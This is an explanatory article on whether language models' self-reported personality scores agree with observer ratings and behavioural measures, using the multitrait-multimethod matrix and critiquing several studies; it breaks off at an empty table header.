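# Agreement between self-reported and observed traits in language models: multitrait-multimethod evidence

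## Traits, methods and the multitrait-multimethod matrix

A multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations between measurements of several traits, each measured in several ways. Psychologists use it to check whether a test score reflects the trait it is meant to measure or mainly the method used to measure it. Since 2023, researchers have applied the same check to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models will fill in a personality questionnaire when asked, and their answers can be scored for agreeableness or caution just as a person's can. It is less clear how much such a score reveals about the model's behavior. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) noted that consistent answers on an agreeableness questionnaire need not reflect a tendency to behave agreeably in other tasks.

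A developer who wants to know whether a model is cautious would like to rely on a questionnaire, which takes minutes to run, because observing the model across hundreds of tasks takes much longer. That is reasonable only if the two methods agree, and agree because both measure caution.

### Traits and the Big Five

A trait is a lasting tendency on which respondents differ, such as extraversion or caution. The differences are necessary because a correlation could not detect caution if every respondent were equally cautious, even if all of them were very cautious.

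Most personality research uses the Big Five, a set of broad traits that psychologists have found using questionnaires in many languages and cultures. Openness covers curiosity and an interest in art and ideas. Conscientiousness covers order and diligence, extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy, and agreeableness covers warmth and cooperation. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel anxiety and distress; many researchers reverse the scoring and call it emotional stability.

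Psychologists derived these traits from people, and language models may not differ along the same dimensions. Serapio-García and colleagues refer only to "synthetic" personality in models. Other researchers prefer narrower tendencies, such as financial risk-taking or modesty, which are easier to link to a particular choice.

### Three methods, applied to a language model

Self-report means a model's answers to questionnaire items about itself. For example, Serapio-García and colleagues had models rate how accurately the statement "I value cooperation over competition" described them, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). They compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the five possible ratings and took the most likely one as its response. They presented each item separately so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. The trait score combines all the items for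 that trait. Some items are reverse-keyed, which means that agreement indicates a low level of the trait (for example, "I prefer to keep quiet" on an extraversion scale), so researchers reverse those ratings before adding them to the score.

An observer rating is a trait score given by a person or another model that has talked with the model being rated or read its conversations. The items can be the same kind of statements used in self-reports, but written in the third person. For example, a user might chat with the model for half an hour and then rate how well "is talkative" describes it. Research on people similarly uses spouses, friends and colleagues as observers.

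A behavioural measure is a score that researchers compute from what a model does in a task, a scenario or a recorded piece of work. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 3,200 scenarios around 20 tendencies. In the scenarios for organisation, the model can either start with a loose arrangement and adapt it along the way or set up fixed categories first. The score is the share of these scenarios in which it takes the second, more organised course. Both options have to look competent, because a model would choose a good option over a bad one regardless of how organised it tends to be.

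An LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's output, can be used in either of the methods that do not rely on self-description. If it reads a conversation and scores the speaker's extraversion, that score is an observer rating. It can also mark whether a single answer took the organised course of action, and these marks can be used to compute a behavioural measure. Liu and colleagues scored open-ended answers in a similar way.

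A correlation also has to be computed across a set of respondents. In research on language models, the respondents may be different models, prompted personas (characters that researchers tell one model to play), or runs of one model under varied settings, and the choice can change the correlations considerably. Serapio-García and colleagues, for instance, combined 50 short self-descriptions with varied instructions and answer formats into 1,250 profiles for each model, and treated each profile as a respondent.

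### The matrix and its criteria

Campbell and Fiske introduced the matrix in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They treated every test as a "trait-method unit". A questionnaire on courtesy includes content about courtesy, but it also has a rating scale, a style of wording and a person filling it in, as a questionnaire on honesty would. Method variance is the variation in scores that comes from these shared features. Separating it from variation in the trait requires more than one trait and more than one method.

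With several of each, the correlations fall into four kinds of cell:

- Reliabilities, on the main diagonal. Reliability is the share of variation in a score that would recur if researchers repeated the measurement.
- Correlations between measures of the same trait by different methods, such as self-reported and observed caution. Campbell and Fiske called a run of these a validity diagonal.
- Correlations between different traits under the same method, such as self-reported caution and self-reported agreeableness.
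- Correlations between different traits under different methods, such as self-reported caution and observed agreeableness. These measures have neither trait nor method in common, so they serve as the baseline.

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. First, measures of the same trait by different methods should have correlations that are significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing, which is convergent validity. The other three requirements concern discriminant validity, the condition that different traits correlate less than measures of the same trait do. Second, each same-trait correlation should exceed the baseline correlations in its row and column, which are between different traits measured by different methods. Third, it should exceed the correlations that the same measure has with other traits under the same method. Fourth, the traits should relate to one another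 in the same pattern across all methods and pairs of methods. Campbell and Fiske remarked that the second requirement might seem too obvious to state, but that published tests often failed to meet it.

Campbell and Fiske treated reliability and validity as regions of one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two very similar procedures, and validity is agreement between two very different ones. Two questionnaires that put similar statements to the same respondent are therefore close to the reliability end, even when their publishers and wording differ. A questionnaire and a record of behaviour are at the validity end.

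The multitrait-multimethod matrix consists of correlations, which uniform shifts do not affect. If every model overstated its own caution by 20 points on a 100-point scale, the correlation between self-reported and observed caution would stay the same.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers assess agreeableness and caution in a set of models using self-reports, observer ratings and behavioural measures. The figures in the next two tables are invented. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait are in bold.

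A matrix that passes:

| | Agreeable, self | Cautious, self | Agreeable, observer | Cautious, observer | Agreeable, behaviour | Cautious, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable, self | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Cautious, self | 0.32 | (0.80) | | | | |
| Agreeable, observer | **0.56** | 0.14 | (0.74) | | | |
| Cautious, observer | 0.14 | **0.56** | 0.37 | (0.74) | | |
| Agreeable, behaviour | **0.48** | 0.12 | **0.42** | 0.11 | (0.45) | |
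| Cautious, behaviour | 0.12 | **0.48** | 0.11 | **0.42** | 0.18 | (0.45) |

The bold values run from 0.42 to 0.56. They beat the baseline, which never rises above 0.14, and they beat the correlations between the two traits under one method, which reach 0.37 at most. (Two traits give only one correlation per method, so a test of the pattern among traits would need at least a third.)

A matrix in which method variance dominates:

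| | Agreeable, self | Cautious, self | Agreeable, observer | Cautious, observer | Agreeable, behaviour | Cautious, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable, self | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Cautious, self | 0.73 | (0.80) | | | | |
| Agreeable, observer | **0.12** | 0.03 | (0.74) | | | |
| Cautious, observer | 0.03 | **0.12** | 0.62 | (0.74) | | |
| Agreeable, behaviour | **0.09** | 0.02 | **0.12** | 0.03 | (0.45) | |
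| Cautious, behaviour | 0.02 | **0.09** | 0.03 | **0.12** | 0.38 | (0.45) |

The reliabilities are unchanged, so a researcher who looked only at them would notice nothing wrong. But self-reported agreeableness now correlates with self-reported caution at 0.73, and neither correlates much with what observers see. Response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale or one labelled option whatever the item says, could produce this pattern. Reverse-keyed items help researchers separate this bias from the trait within a single questionnaire. The bold values still exceed the baseline, though with 50 models a correlation of 0.12 would be indistinguishable from zero.

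Campbell and Fiske reprinted data from the 1930s on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive. Classmates' ratings of the four traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but their ratings of each trait correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. Method variance usually exceeded trait variance across the published matrices they collected.

Campbell and Fiske listed three possible reasons why two methods of measuring a trait might fail to converge. Both methods may be inadequate. One method may be sound while the other measures something else, and unexpectedly high correlations with a different trait can hint at what that is. Or what looked like a single trait may be a set of separate responses to separate situations. All three explanations appear in the research on language models.

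### Trait, method and error

Both invented matrices come from one simple model of a score:

score = a × trait + b × method + error

Here a is the trait's weight under a given method, b is the weight of the method's own influence, t is the correlation between the two traits, and m is the correlation between the effects of two methods. Subscripts number the methods. If the trait, the method effect and the score each have a variance of 1, and trait, method and error are unrelated, these quantities determine the expected value of each kind of cell.

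| Kind of cell | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| Reliability | a₁² + b₁² |
| Same trait, different method | a₁a₂ + b₁b₂m |
| Different trait, same method | a₁²t + b₁² |
| Different trait, different method | a₁a₂t + b₁b₂m |

Error appears in none of these expressions, but it lowers all four kinds of correlation because it makes up the variance not due to the trait or the method. Method variance counts in full towards reliability and towards the correlation between different traits measured by the same method, so a questionnaire can be consistent but uninformative. In the passing matrix, the trait accounts for 64% of the variance in self-reports and the method for 16%. In the failing matrix, the shares are 9% and 71%. In both, error accounts for 20%, t is 0.25 and m is zero.

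When m is above zero, the methods share a bias that makes convergence look better than it is. Suppose the observer in the failing matrix is an LLM judge with some of the same leanings as the models under test, so that m between self-report and observer rating is 0.3. The correlation for the same trait rises from 0.12 to 0.31, which would look respectable in a study of people, but the baseline also rises, from 0.03 to 0.22. Subtracting the baseline from the same-trait correlation removes the shared bias and leaves a₁a₂(1 − t), which is 0.09 in both cases. Campbell and Fiske likewise argued that researchers can rarely expect wholly independent methods and should look at how far the validity diagonal rises above the baseline.

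Statisticians have since tried to estimate the weights directly. The correlated-trait correlated-method model has the form given above and leaves the correlations among traits and among methods free. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, describe it as the conceptual gold standard but hard to use in practice, because the estimation often breaks down even on simulated data built to fit the model. They propose to keep the 1959 criteria but measure each trait-method combination with several indicators, remove random error with a measurement model, and test every comparison for significance. Few studies of language models have data of that kind, so the plain matrix is still the usual tool.

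What counts as method depends on the researcher's purpose. A readiness to agree with any statement is a nuisance to a researcher measuring agreeableness, but it may be what a researcher studying flattery in chatbots wants to measure. Campbell and Fiske conceded this in 1959. Marsh and colleagues go further and treat traits and methods as interchangeable dimensions of the design, either of which may be of interest.

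### Correction for unreliability

Since error lowers every correlation, two noisy measures of the same thing will agree poorly. The standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

corrected r = r ÷ √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

In the passing matrix, self-reported and behavioural caution correlate at 0.48, with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.45. Corrected for unreliability, the correlation is 0.48 ÷ √(0.80 × 0.45) = 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 0.80. Even if the two measures captured exactly the same thing, their expected correlation before correction would be no higher than 0.60.

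Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation in the failing matrix only from 0.09 to 0.15, so the matrix still fails. In the passing matrix, the corrected correlation is 0.80 rather than 1 because the correction does not remove method variance, which is part of the reliable score. The result also depends on which reliability estimate researchers use. A behavioural score may be stable when they repeat the same scenarios but change when they write new ones, and using the lower of the two estimates gives a larger corrected correlation.

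### Human benchmarks

A correlation of 0.3 between the traits a model reports and the traits its users observe could be good or bad. The natural comparison is with how well the same methods agree in people, where correlations are lower than most newcomers expect.

*An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) is the fullest source on how self-ratings compare with observer ratings. Its meta-analyses cover 44,178 people. Connelly and Ones adjusted each self–other correlation to the value expected with a single observer. The averages for four of the Big Five were as follows.

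| Observer | Extraversion | Openness | Emotional stability | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family member | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Friend | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Work colleague | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Stranger | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| All observers | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

After the meta-analysts corrected for instability over time, agreement between self-ratings and observer ratings was 0.50 for conscientiousness and 0.51 for extraversion. A heavier correction, for disagreement among observers, raises the extraversion figure to 0.77. That figure estimates how well a self-rating would agree with the pooled ratings of very many observers, so it would be the wrong standard for a study in which one user rates one chatbot.

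The row for strangers may be the fairest comparison for such a study. A user who has chatted with a model for a few minutes knows it about as well as strangers in a laboratory know each other, and has only text to judge from. Connelly and Ones found that strangers who saw only text or electronic messages agreed with one another least, at 0.09 for emotional stability and 0.23 for extraversion. Averaging ratings over several observers makes them much more reliable. When two observers typically agree at 0.30, it takes ten to produce an average rating with a reliability above 0.80.

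Campbell and Fiske had a full matrix for 22 traits in 124 first-year clinical psychology students, who rated themselves and the three teammates they had lived with for six days. Correlations between self-ratings and teammates' ratings of the same trait ranged from −0.07 (self-centred) to 0.46 (assertive), with an average of about 0.21. Even self-rated assertiveness correlated slightly more with teammates' ratings of talkativeness (0.48) than with their ratings of assertiveness. The weak agreement was partly due to students rating themselves favourably, which narrowed the range of their self-ratings. Campbell and Fiske nonetheless considered a selection from this matrix typical of the best that trait ratings could then offer.

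The Big Five show better discriminant validity when ratings come from different kinds of informant. Biesanz and West (2004), in *Towards understanding assessments of the big five*, compared self-reports across three occasions and ratings across the self, peers and parents. Self-reports were stable over time, but the five traits were moderately correlated with one another. Across different kinds of informant, ratings of the same trait converged and the correlations between different traits disappeared. In the model above, this means that t was close to zero, and much of the apparent overlap between the traits came from having one person rate them all. A study that relies only on a language model's self-reports cannot distinguish this kind of overlap from real correlation between traits.

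Agreement between questionnaires and laboratory tasks is lower still. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, collected large studies and meta-analyses of self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity, and found average correlations between 0 and 0.20. A near-zero correlation between a model's questionnaire score and its behaviour in a task therefore does not by itself show that the model differs from people in this respect.

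They trace part of the weakness to the tasks. Reliability is the variance between individuals divided by that variance plus error variance, and experimenters designed many classic tasks to affect everybody the same way. In the Stroop task, people must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Nearly everyone slows down by a similar amount, so the effect is robust but the task is a poor measure of how people differ. Too few trials, noise in the room and passing moods add error.

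Unreliability cannot fully explain the weak correlations, since some reliable tasks also correlate weakly with questionnaires and correcting for unreliability does not always help. Dang and colleagues argue that the two methods require different things of people. A task records performance in one unusual, tightly structured situation, usually with the instruction to do one's best, while a questionnaire draws on a person's impression of how they usually behave in everyday life. For example, people with high scores for narcissism or psychopathy report little empathy, yet score no worse than others on reliable tests of the ability to empathise.

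With language models, researchers can overcome the shortage of trials by running a task thousands of times at little cost, but creating differences between respondents is harder. If developers train their models to be similarly polite and careful, the variance between models shrinks, which lowers reliability and correlations.

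## Agreement between two personality questionnaires

Serapio-García and colleagues made the first prominent use of the multitrait-multimethod matrix on language models. Their 2023 preprint covered five versions of PaLM, which Google has since replaced. The figures below come from a later revision that covers 18 models, as does the version that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, an announcement from Cambridge Judge Business School, describes the work as the first scientifically validated personality test framework for popular chatbots, and most of that validation consists of agreement between two questionnaires.

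The 18 models are the five from the PaLM family, six from Meta's Llama 2 family, four from Mistral, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The newest, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, is several generations old. Six of the 18 are base models, trained only to continue text. The other twelve were further trained to follow instructions.

### Making 1,250 respondents from one model

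A model answering one prompt counts as only one respondent, so the researchers varied the prompt. Each prompt told the model to respond in a way that matched a short description of a person, then gave an introductory phrase, one questionnaire item and a rating scale. The researchers drew 50 descriptions at random from PersonaChat, a crowd-sourced collection of fictional personas. One describes a roofer who drives a Chevy truck and always has a beer after work. They combined the descriptions with five introductory phrases, such as "Thinking about the statement" and "Regarding the statement", and five wordings of the scale, which gives the 1,250 profiles mentioned earlier (50 × 5 × 5). The model answered both questionnaires under every profile, so each profile has a pair of scores for each trait.

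The longer questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, has 300 statements, 60 for each of the Big Five traits. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 short items, such as "is talkative", and comes from a different research tradition, based on the adjectives people use to describe one another. On both questionnaires, a trait score is the average rating of its items, from 1 to 5.

These 1,250 respondents come from only 50 descriptions, each used 25 times with nearly synonymous wording around it, and two of the descriptions are of the same widow who wants to photograph her travels. The significance tests nonetheless treat the sample size as 1,250. For a correlation of 0.90, the 95% confidence interval is 0.89 to 0.91 with a sample of 1,250 and 0.83 to 0.94 with a sample of 50. A very high correlation is still clearly high with the wider interval, but small differences between models may no longer be statistically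 significant. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge the duplication when they explain why they did not rely on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which items vary together. They write that the prompts did not produce enough random individual variation for it.

If the prompt tells GPT-4o to answer as the roofer, "you" in the questionnaire means the roofer, and the scores describe the roofer's personality. A high correlation across the profiles therefore shows that GPT-4o portrays each character consistently from one questionnaire to the other, but not whether GPT-4o is more agreeable than Llama 2-Chat, or what either model is like without an assigned character.

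### Convergent and discriminant results

Before comparing the questionnaires, the researchers checked whether each was reliable. They required three reliability indices to be at least 0.70 for every trait. One of these, Cronbach's alpha, is high when answers to the items on a scale correlate with each other. For GPT-4o, alpha on the IPIP-NEO was between 0.95 and 0.97. For the three Llama 2 base models, it was close to zero on most traits. The researchers note that alpha also rises with the number of items. With 60 items per trait, an average correlation of about 0.35 between items is enough for an alpha of 0.97.

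For convergent validity, the correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait had to average at least 0.60. For discriminant validity, the researchers calculated a gap for each trait:

gap = same-trait correlation − average correlation with the other traits

Both terms in the gap use only correlations between the two questionnaires, and the second uses their absolute values. The average gap over the five traits had to be at least 0.40. That threshold comes from a statistics textbook that calls correlations of 0.40 or more "moderate", but the gap is a difference between correlations. Campbell and Fiske set no minimum gap. The gap also leaves out their comparison with correlations between different traits *within* a questionnaire.

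| Model | Same trait | Different traits | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

(The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding. The numbers followed by B are billions of parameters, a measure of a model's size.)

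Mistral 7B Instruct clearly failed, with same-trait correlations that averaged 0.28 and barely exceeded its different-trait correlations. GPT-4o passed easily. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on discriminant validity because its different-trait correlations averaged 0.55, although its convergence was excellent.

Seven of the 18 models reached the 0.40 gap, all of them instruction-tuned, though some only barely. The detailed results list gaps of 0.42 for Llama 2-Chat 70B and 0.43 for GPT-4o mini, but a summary table in the same preprint lists 0.39 and 0.38, which would both fail. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct passed with exactly 0.40, yet in an exploratory factor analysis fewer than 45% of its IPIP-NEO items grouped with the trait they belong to in people, compared with more than 72% for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B.

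There are good reasons to take the stronger results seriously. All six base models failed under the same prompts, so the procedure does not produce agreement automatically. The model saw each item separately, so it could not copy its earlier answers. The two questionnaires differ in length and origin. Within the Flan-PaLM and Llama 2-Chat families, the gap widened steadily with size, as one would expect if larger models were better at whatever the scores reflect. Serapio-García and colleagues limit their claim to some models "under specific prompting configurations", and within those limits they showed that a capable instruction-tuned model gives orderly answers to a personality questionnaire.

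### Two questionnaires as nearly one method

When one respondent answers two questionnaires, the agreement between them is closer to reliability than to validity on Campbell and Fiske's continuum. Where fully independent methods are not possible, Campbell and Fiske advised researchers to vary the source of the data, the situation, the observer's role and the scoring procedure. In this study, the same model reads the same character description and answers both questionnaires on a five-point scale. Only the items and the exact wording of the scale differ.

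One of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske reprinted shows how much shared method variance can matter in people. It covers five traits, each measured by a personality inventory, self-ratings and peer ratings. The same-trait correlations average 0.52 between the inventory and the self-ratings, and 0.33 between the inventory and the peer ratings. Campbell and Fiske described the higher set as inflated, because the inventory and the self-ratings share method variance.

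Like subtracting the baseline, using the gap removes most of any bias that affects all traits alike, such as a readiness to agree with every statement. GPT-4o's gap of 0.48 therefore needs another explanation. It is less certain how much of its 0.90 is due to traits. In the simple model of trait, method and error set out earlier, the trait part could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.90. It would be 0.48 if the five traits were unrelated and the questionnaires' shared method produced all of the 0.42, and 0.90 if the shared method contributed nothing and the traits correlated at 0.47.

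Campbell and Fiske found the same ambiguity in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used verbal and pictorial questions. Scores on the same subject correlated across the two formats at 0.61 and 0.51, but scores on different subjects correlated at 0.49 and 0.45. The overlap could come from workshop experience, which teaches both subjects, or from the multiple-choice format, which all the questions shared. They thought the overlap could not be interpreted without adding more distinct methods and more independent traits.

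Subtraction also doesn't remove anything that the questionnaires share trait by trait, and the most obvious candidate is the meaning of their statements. Several of the 50 descriptions mention personality directly. One person is "usually very shy", and people notice how organised another is. A model that has read that a character is shy will give low ratings to "is talkative" and "I am the life of the party", because both are about sociability, but it will not lower its rating for tidiness. The model can therefore produce high same-trait correlations and a wide gap just by recognising which statements belong together and keeping a consistent picture of the character.

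This is a real ability that the base models lacked, but a model could have it without any tendency to act sociably outside the questionnaire. In line with this, the researchers suggest that whatever makes models good at following instructions and understanding language also helps them emulate personality traits. They note that the validity figures improved along with reading comprehension and reasoning.

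The researchers also compared the IPIP-NEO with 11 other scales covering emotions, aggression, values and creativity. For Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated with valuing achievement at 0.74 and with valuing conformity at 0.73. Those scales are also questionnaires, answered by the same profiles. The researchers counted a correlation as a success if it matched or exceeded the one reported for people. But an unusually high correlation between two questionnaires can also result from their shared method, so exceeding the human figure is weak evidence of validity.

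### The social media test

Serapio-García and colleagues themselves acknowledged that agreement among questionnaires might be an artefact of "common method bias", so they compared questionnaire scores with text the models wrote.

This test used stronger prompts. They combined 104 adjectives for the high and low ends of the Big Five with words such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely", giving nine levels for each trait. A prompt for slightly low extraversion describes someone as a bit introverted, a bit silent, a bit timid and so on. Five traits at nine levels, each combined with the 50 descriptions, make 2,250 prompts. Four models (Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o) completed the IPIP-NEO under every prompt, then wrote Facebook status updates about work, family, romance and other everyday subjects under the same prompts. The target was 225,000 updates from Flan-PaLM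 540B and 1.125 million from each of the others.

The researchers scored the posts with Apply Magic Sauce, a research tool that predicts a writer's Big Five scores from text. Its developers had trained it on a dataset of people's real status updates that was never public, so the tested models should not have learned from it. The posts therefore give a behavioural measure that uses a different kind of response and an independent scorer, which is much closer to what Campbell and Fiske asked for than a second questionnaire.

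The average correlation between questionnaire scores and post scores for the same trait was 0.67 across the four models, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. Each of the four models exceeded the human figure. Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire scores accurately capture personality levels that appear in later behaviour.

They report this agreement trait by trait but omit the corresponding correlations between different traits, so the validity diagonal of 0.67 has no baseline for comparison. A post that seems cheerful might raise the scores for extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability together, and the diagonal alone would not reveal this.

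### The prompt as a common cause

The same prompt produced both the questionnaire answers and the posts, which is the more serious problem. If a prompt describes someone as extremely talkative and bold, a model that follows instructions will choose high ratings on extraversion items and write outgoing posts. The two scores will then correlate even if nothing else connects them.

The published figures allow a rough check. They give the correlation between the level that the researchers requested and each of the two scores.

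| Trait | GPT-4o: level and questionnaire | GPT-4o: level and posts | Flan-PaLM 540B: level and questionnaire | Flan-PaLM 540B: level and posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Neuroticism | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Openness | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.47 |

If the requested level were the only link between the two scores, their expected correlation would be roughly the product of each score's correlation with that level. For extraversion in GPT-4o, that is 0.98 × 0.83 = 0.81, and the average over all four models and five traits is about 0.73. The observed 0.67 is not strictly comparable, because it comes from ordinary correlations over all 2,250 prompts, while the table gives rank correlations over the 450 prompts aimed at each trait. Still, the prompt is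 clearly strong enough to account for agreement of that size, even if no trait of the model contributes.

The questionnaire adds very little information to the prompt, because the requested level and the score correlate at 0.94 to 0.98 in these two models. A researcher could use the prompt to predict the posts without administering the 300 items.

The researchers expected the writing task to limit copying, reasoning that models would draw on deeper associations in language instead of repeating the adjectives. However, their instructions required each update to "reflect the person's character and description", so expressing the assigned trait was part of the task. Some of the high-scoring examples they print stay close to the prompt. The adjectives for high openness include "spontaneous", and in one post the writer claims to be "pretty adventurous and spontaneous". The prompts for low openness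 include "socially conservative", and the sample post for that level is a tirade against liberals. The researchers suggest that such associations may come from bias in the training data, but the prompt is enough to explain them here.

The comparison with people is uneven because the models were told how extraverted to be, while the people in the earlier research were not, either in the questionnaire or on Facebook. The prompts also spread the models' scores widely, which raises correlations. GPT-4o's median extraversion score rose from 1.02 at the lowest requested level to 4.90 at the highest, almost the whole scale. If the spread of a trait among people doubled and everything else stayed the same, a correlation of 0.38 would become about 0.63.

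The posts came only from prompts that set one trait at a time, which is the easier condition. In a separate experiment, the researchers set all five traits at once, each to extremely high or extremely low, in every combination, and repeated the IPIP-NEO. Out of a possible 4 points, the average difference between high and low settings fell from 3.54 to 2.52 for GPT-4o and from 3.14 to 1.33 for Llama 2-Chat 70B. The combinations made the five traits independent by design, so the smaller differences mean that these models had trouble keeping the traits separate. It is unknown whether their posts would still have matched their questionnaire scores under such prompts.

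Serapio-García and colleagues do not discuss the prompt as a rival explanation for the 0.67. They treat the models' response to it as a further success because it means that developers can shape the personality expressed in a model's text. The evidence for this is good. They concede that single requests for posts may give only a partial picture of validity, and they call for tasks with several turns of conversation. They also accept that letting a model answer freely might be more realistic than restricting it to the points on a scale.

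Serapio-García said the method offers a way to test how well an evaluation predicts real-world behaviour (St John's College, Cambridge, *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*). To test this for a model's own traits, researchers would have to remove the effect of the assigned trait level. They could calculate the correlation separately within each of the nine levels, so that the prompts being compared all specify the same amount of the trait. Or they could assign no character and compare the default answers and behaviour of different models.

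## Chatbots' self-reports compared with ratings by users and observer agents

Observer ratings are a more independent check on a chatbot's self-report than a second self-report questionnaire, because the observer usually has not read the instructions that gave the chatbot its character and must infer its traits from the conversation. Two studies have compared self-reports with observer ratings. One used human users as observers, and the other used language models and compared their ratings with a small set of human ratings as a check.

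### Users' ratings of 500 chatbots

In *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether self-report questionnaires can show developers if a chatbot has the personality they designed. They built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o, each with its own personality design, and had each answer three personality questionnaires. People then talked with the chatbots and rated the personality they perceived and the quality of the interaction.

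The self-reports correlated only weakly with the traits users perceived and with interaction quality. Agreement among the three questionnaires could not make up for these weak correlations, because the same chatbot responded to similar statements in all three.

The result for perceived traits is more informative than the result for interaction quality. Interaction quality is not a measure of any trait, so a questionnaire could measure extraversion perfectly without predicting it. For example, if users like a talkative chatbot for planning a holiday but not for filling in a tax form, the correlation between extraversion scores and quality across both tasks could be close to zero. A weak correlation with quality means the score is a poor predictor of whether people will enjoy the chatbot, while a weak correlation with perceived extraversion raises doubt about whether the score reflects extraversion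 as users experience it.

Weak agreement between chatbots' self-reports and users' ratings may be due to the ratings. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, ran three experiments in which a total of 395 people rated chatbots. The third used the BFI-2, a Big Five questionnaire written for people. Its reliability was poor, and its items did not group into interpretable traits. Across the experiments, agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carried over to chatbots, but extraversion did not emerge as a separate dimension. If users cannot rate a chatbot's extraversion consistently, their ratings will correlate weakly with any self-report, however accurate it is.

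People may also miss small differences in design. In another of these experiments, Dregger and colleagues showed participants videos of a customer-service chatbot with high, medium or low service orientation. The low version scored far below the others on all four aspects that participants rated, but the high and medium versions differed significantly on only one. In a set of chatbots with many finely graded personalities, a questionnaire could therefore detect differences that users would not notice.

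People's self-ratings also agree poorly with strangers' ratings of them, so weak agreement between a chatbot's self-reports and its users' ratings is not unique to machines. However, designed personalities can vary more widely than those of ordinary people.

### Observer agents as friends, relatives and colleagues

Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, replaced most of the human observers with language models, which made it practical to collect many ratings of each subject. They created 100 subject agents, each a copy of GPT-4o with a name, an age, a gender and an assigned level from 1 to 6 on each of the Big Five traits. The prompt described each level with three adjectives, such as "timid", "silent" and "unsociable" for low extraversion, and instructed the agent to reflect these traits in its responses.

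GPT-4o also played each subject's 15 observers: five friends, five relatives and five people from work. The procedure for each pair had four steps.

1. A separate model generated a specific relationship, such as mentor and mentee.
2. It then wrote five everyday scenarios that would give the subject a chance to show its personality, without assuming how the subject would react.
3. The two agents talked through each scenario, starting with the observer, until both indicated that the conversation was over. The observer's prompt did not include the subject's personality.
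4. The observer received the five dialogues and rated the subject on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. The subject rated itself on the same items, with its personality description still in the prompt.

This makes 75 conversations per subject, at a cost of about $2.90. Huang and Hadfi averaged the 15 observers' ratings to get a combined score for each trait.

The self-reports followed the assigned levels almost exactly, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97. The combined observer ratings followed them less closely, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.86 for four traits and 0.55 for openness. This does not make self-report the better measure of behaviour, because the subject had the adjectives in its prompt when it answered and could score itself accurately without having behaved accordingly in any conversation. Huang and Hadfi draw the same conclusion and attribute the near-perfect match to the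 prompt.

Self-reports and observer ratings also agreed closely. With enough observers, the correlation reached about 0.90 for conscientiousness, about 0.85 for extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and 0.65 for openness. Connelly and Ones found much lower correlations in people, even when the observers were family members. The assigned personality is again an obvious common cause. If the assigned level were the only link, the expected correlation for conscientiousness would be about 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81, somewhat below the observed 0.90. The prompt could still explain the difference, because two agents with the same level received different adjectives, which could affect both their self-reports and their conversations.

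Huang and Hadfi report correlations only for matching traits, so these figures, like those from the social media test, have no baseline.

### Human ratings as a check

To find out which method was closer to human judgment, Huang and Hadfi recruited English speakers through the survey platform Prolific. Each participant read five dialogues between one subject and one observer, then rated the subject on the same 50 items. This produced human ratings for 16 subjects, with each rating averaged over two people.

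The study compared users' ratings with self-reports and observer agents' ratings in two ways, and repeated the comparison with two open-weight models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Each cell below gives the self-report figure first, then the figure for observer agents. "Rank" is the rank correlation with users' ratings (higher is better), and "Gap" is the average absolute difference from them on the five-point scale (lower is better).

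| Trait | Rank, GPT-4o | Rank, Qwen2.5 | Rank, Llama 3 | Gap, GPT-4o | Gap, Qwen2.5 | Gap, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
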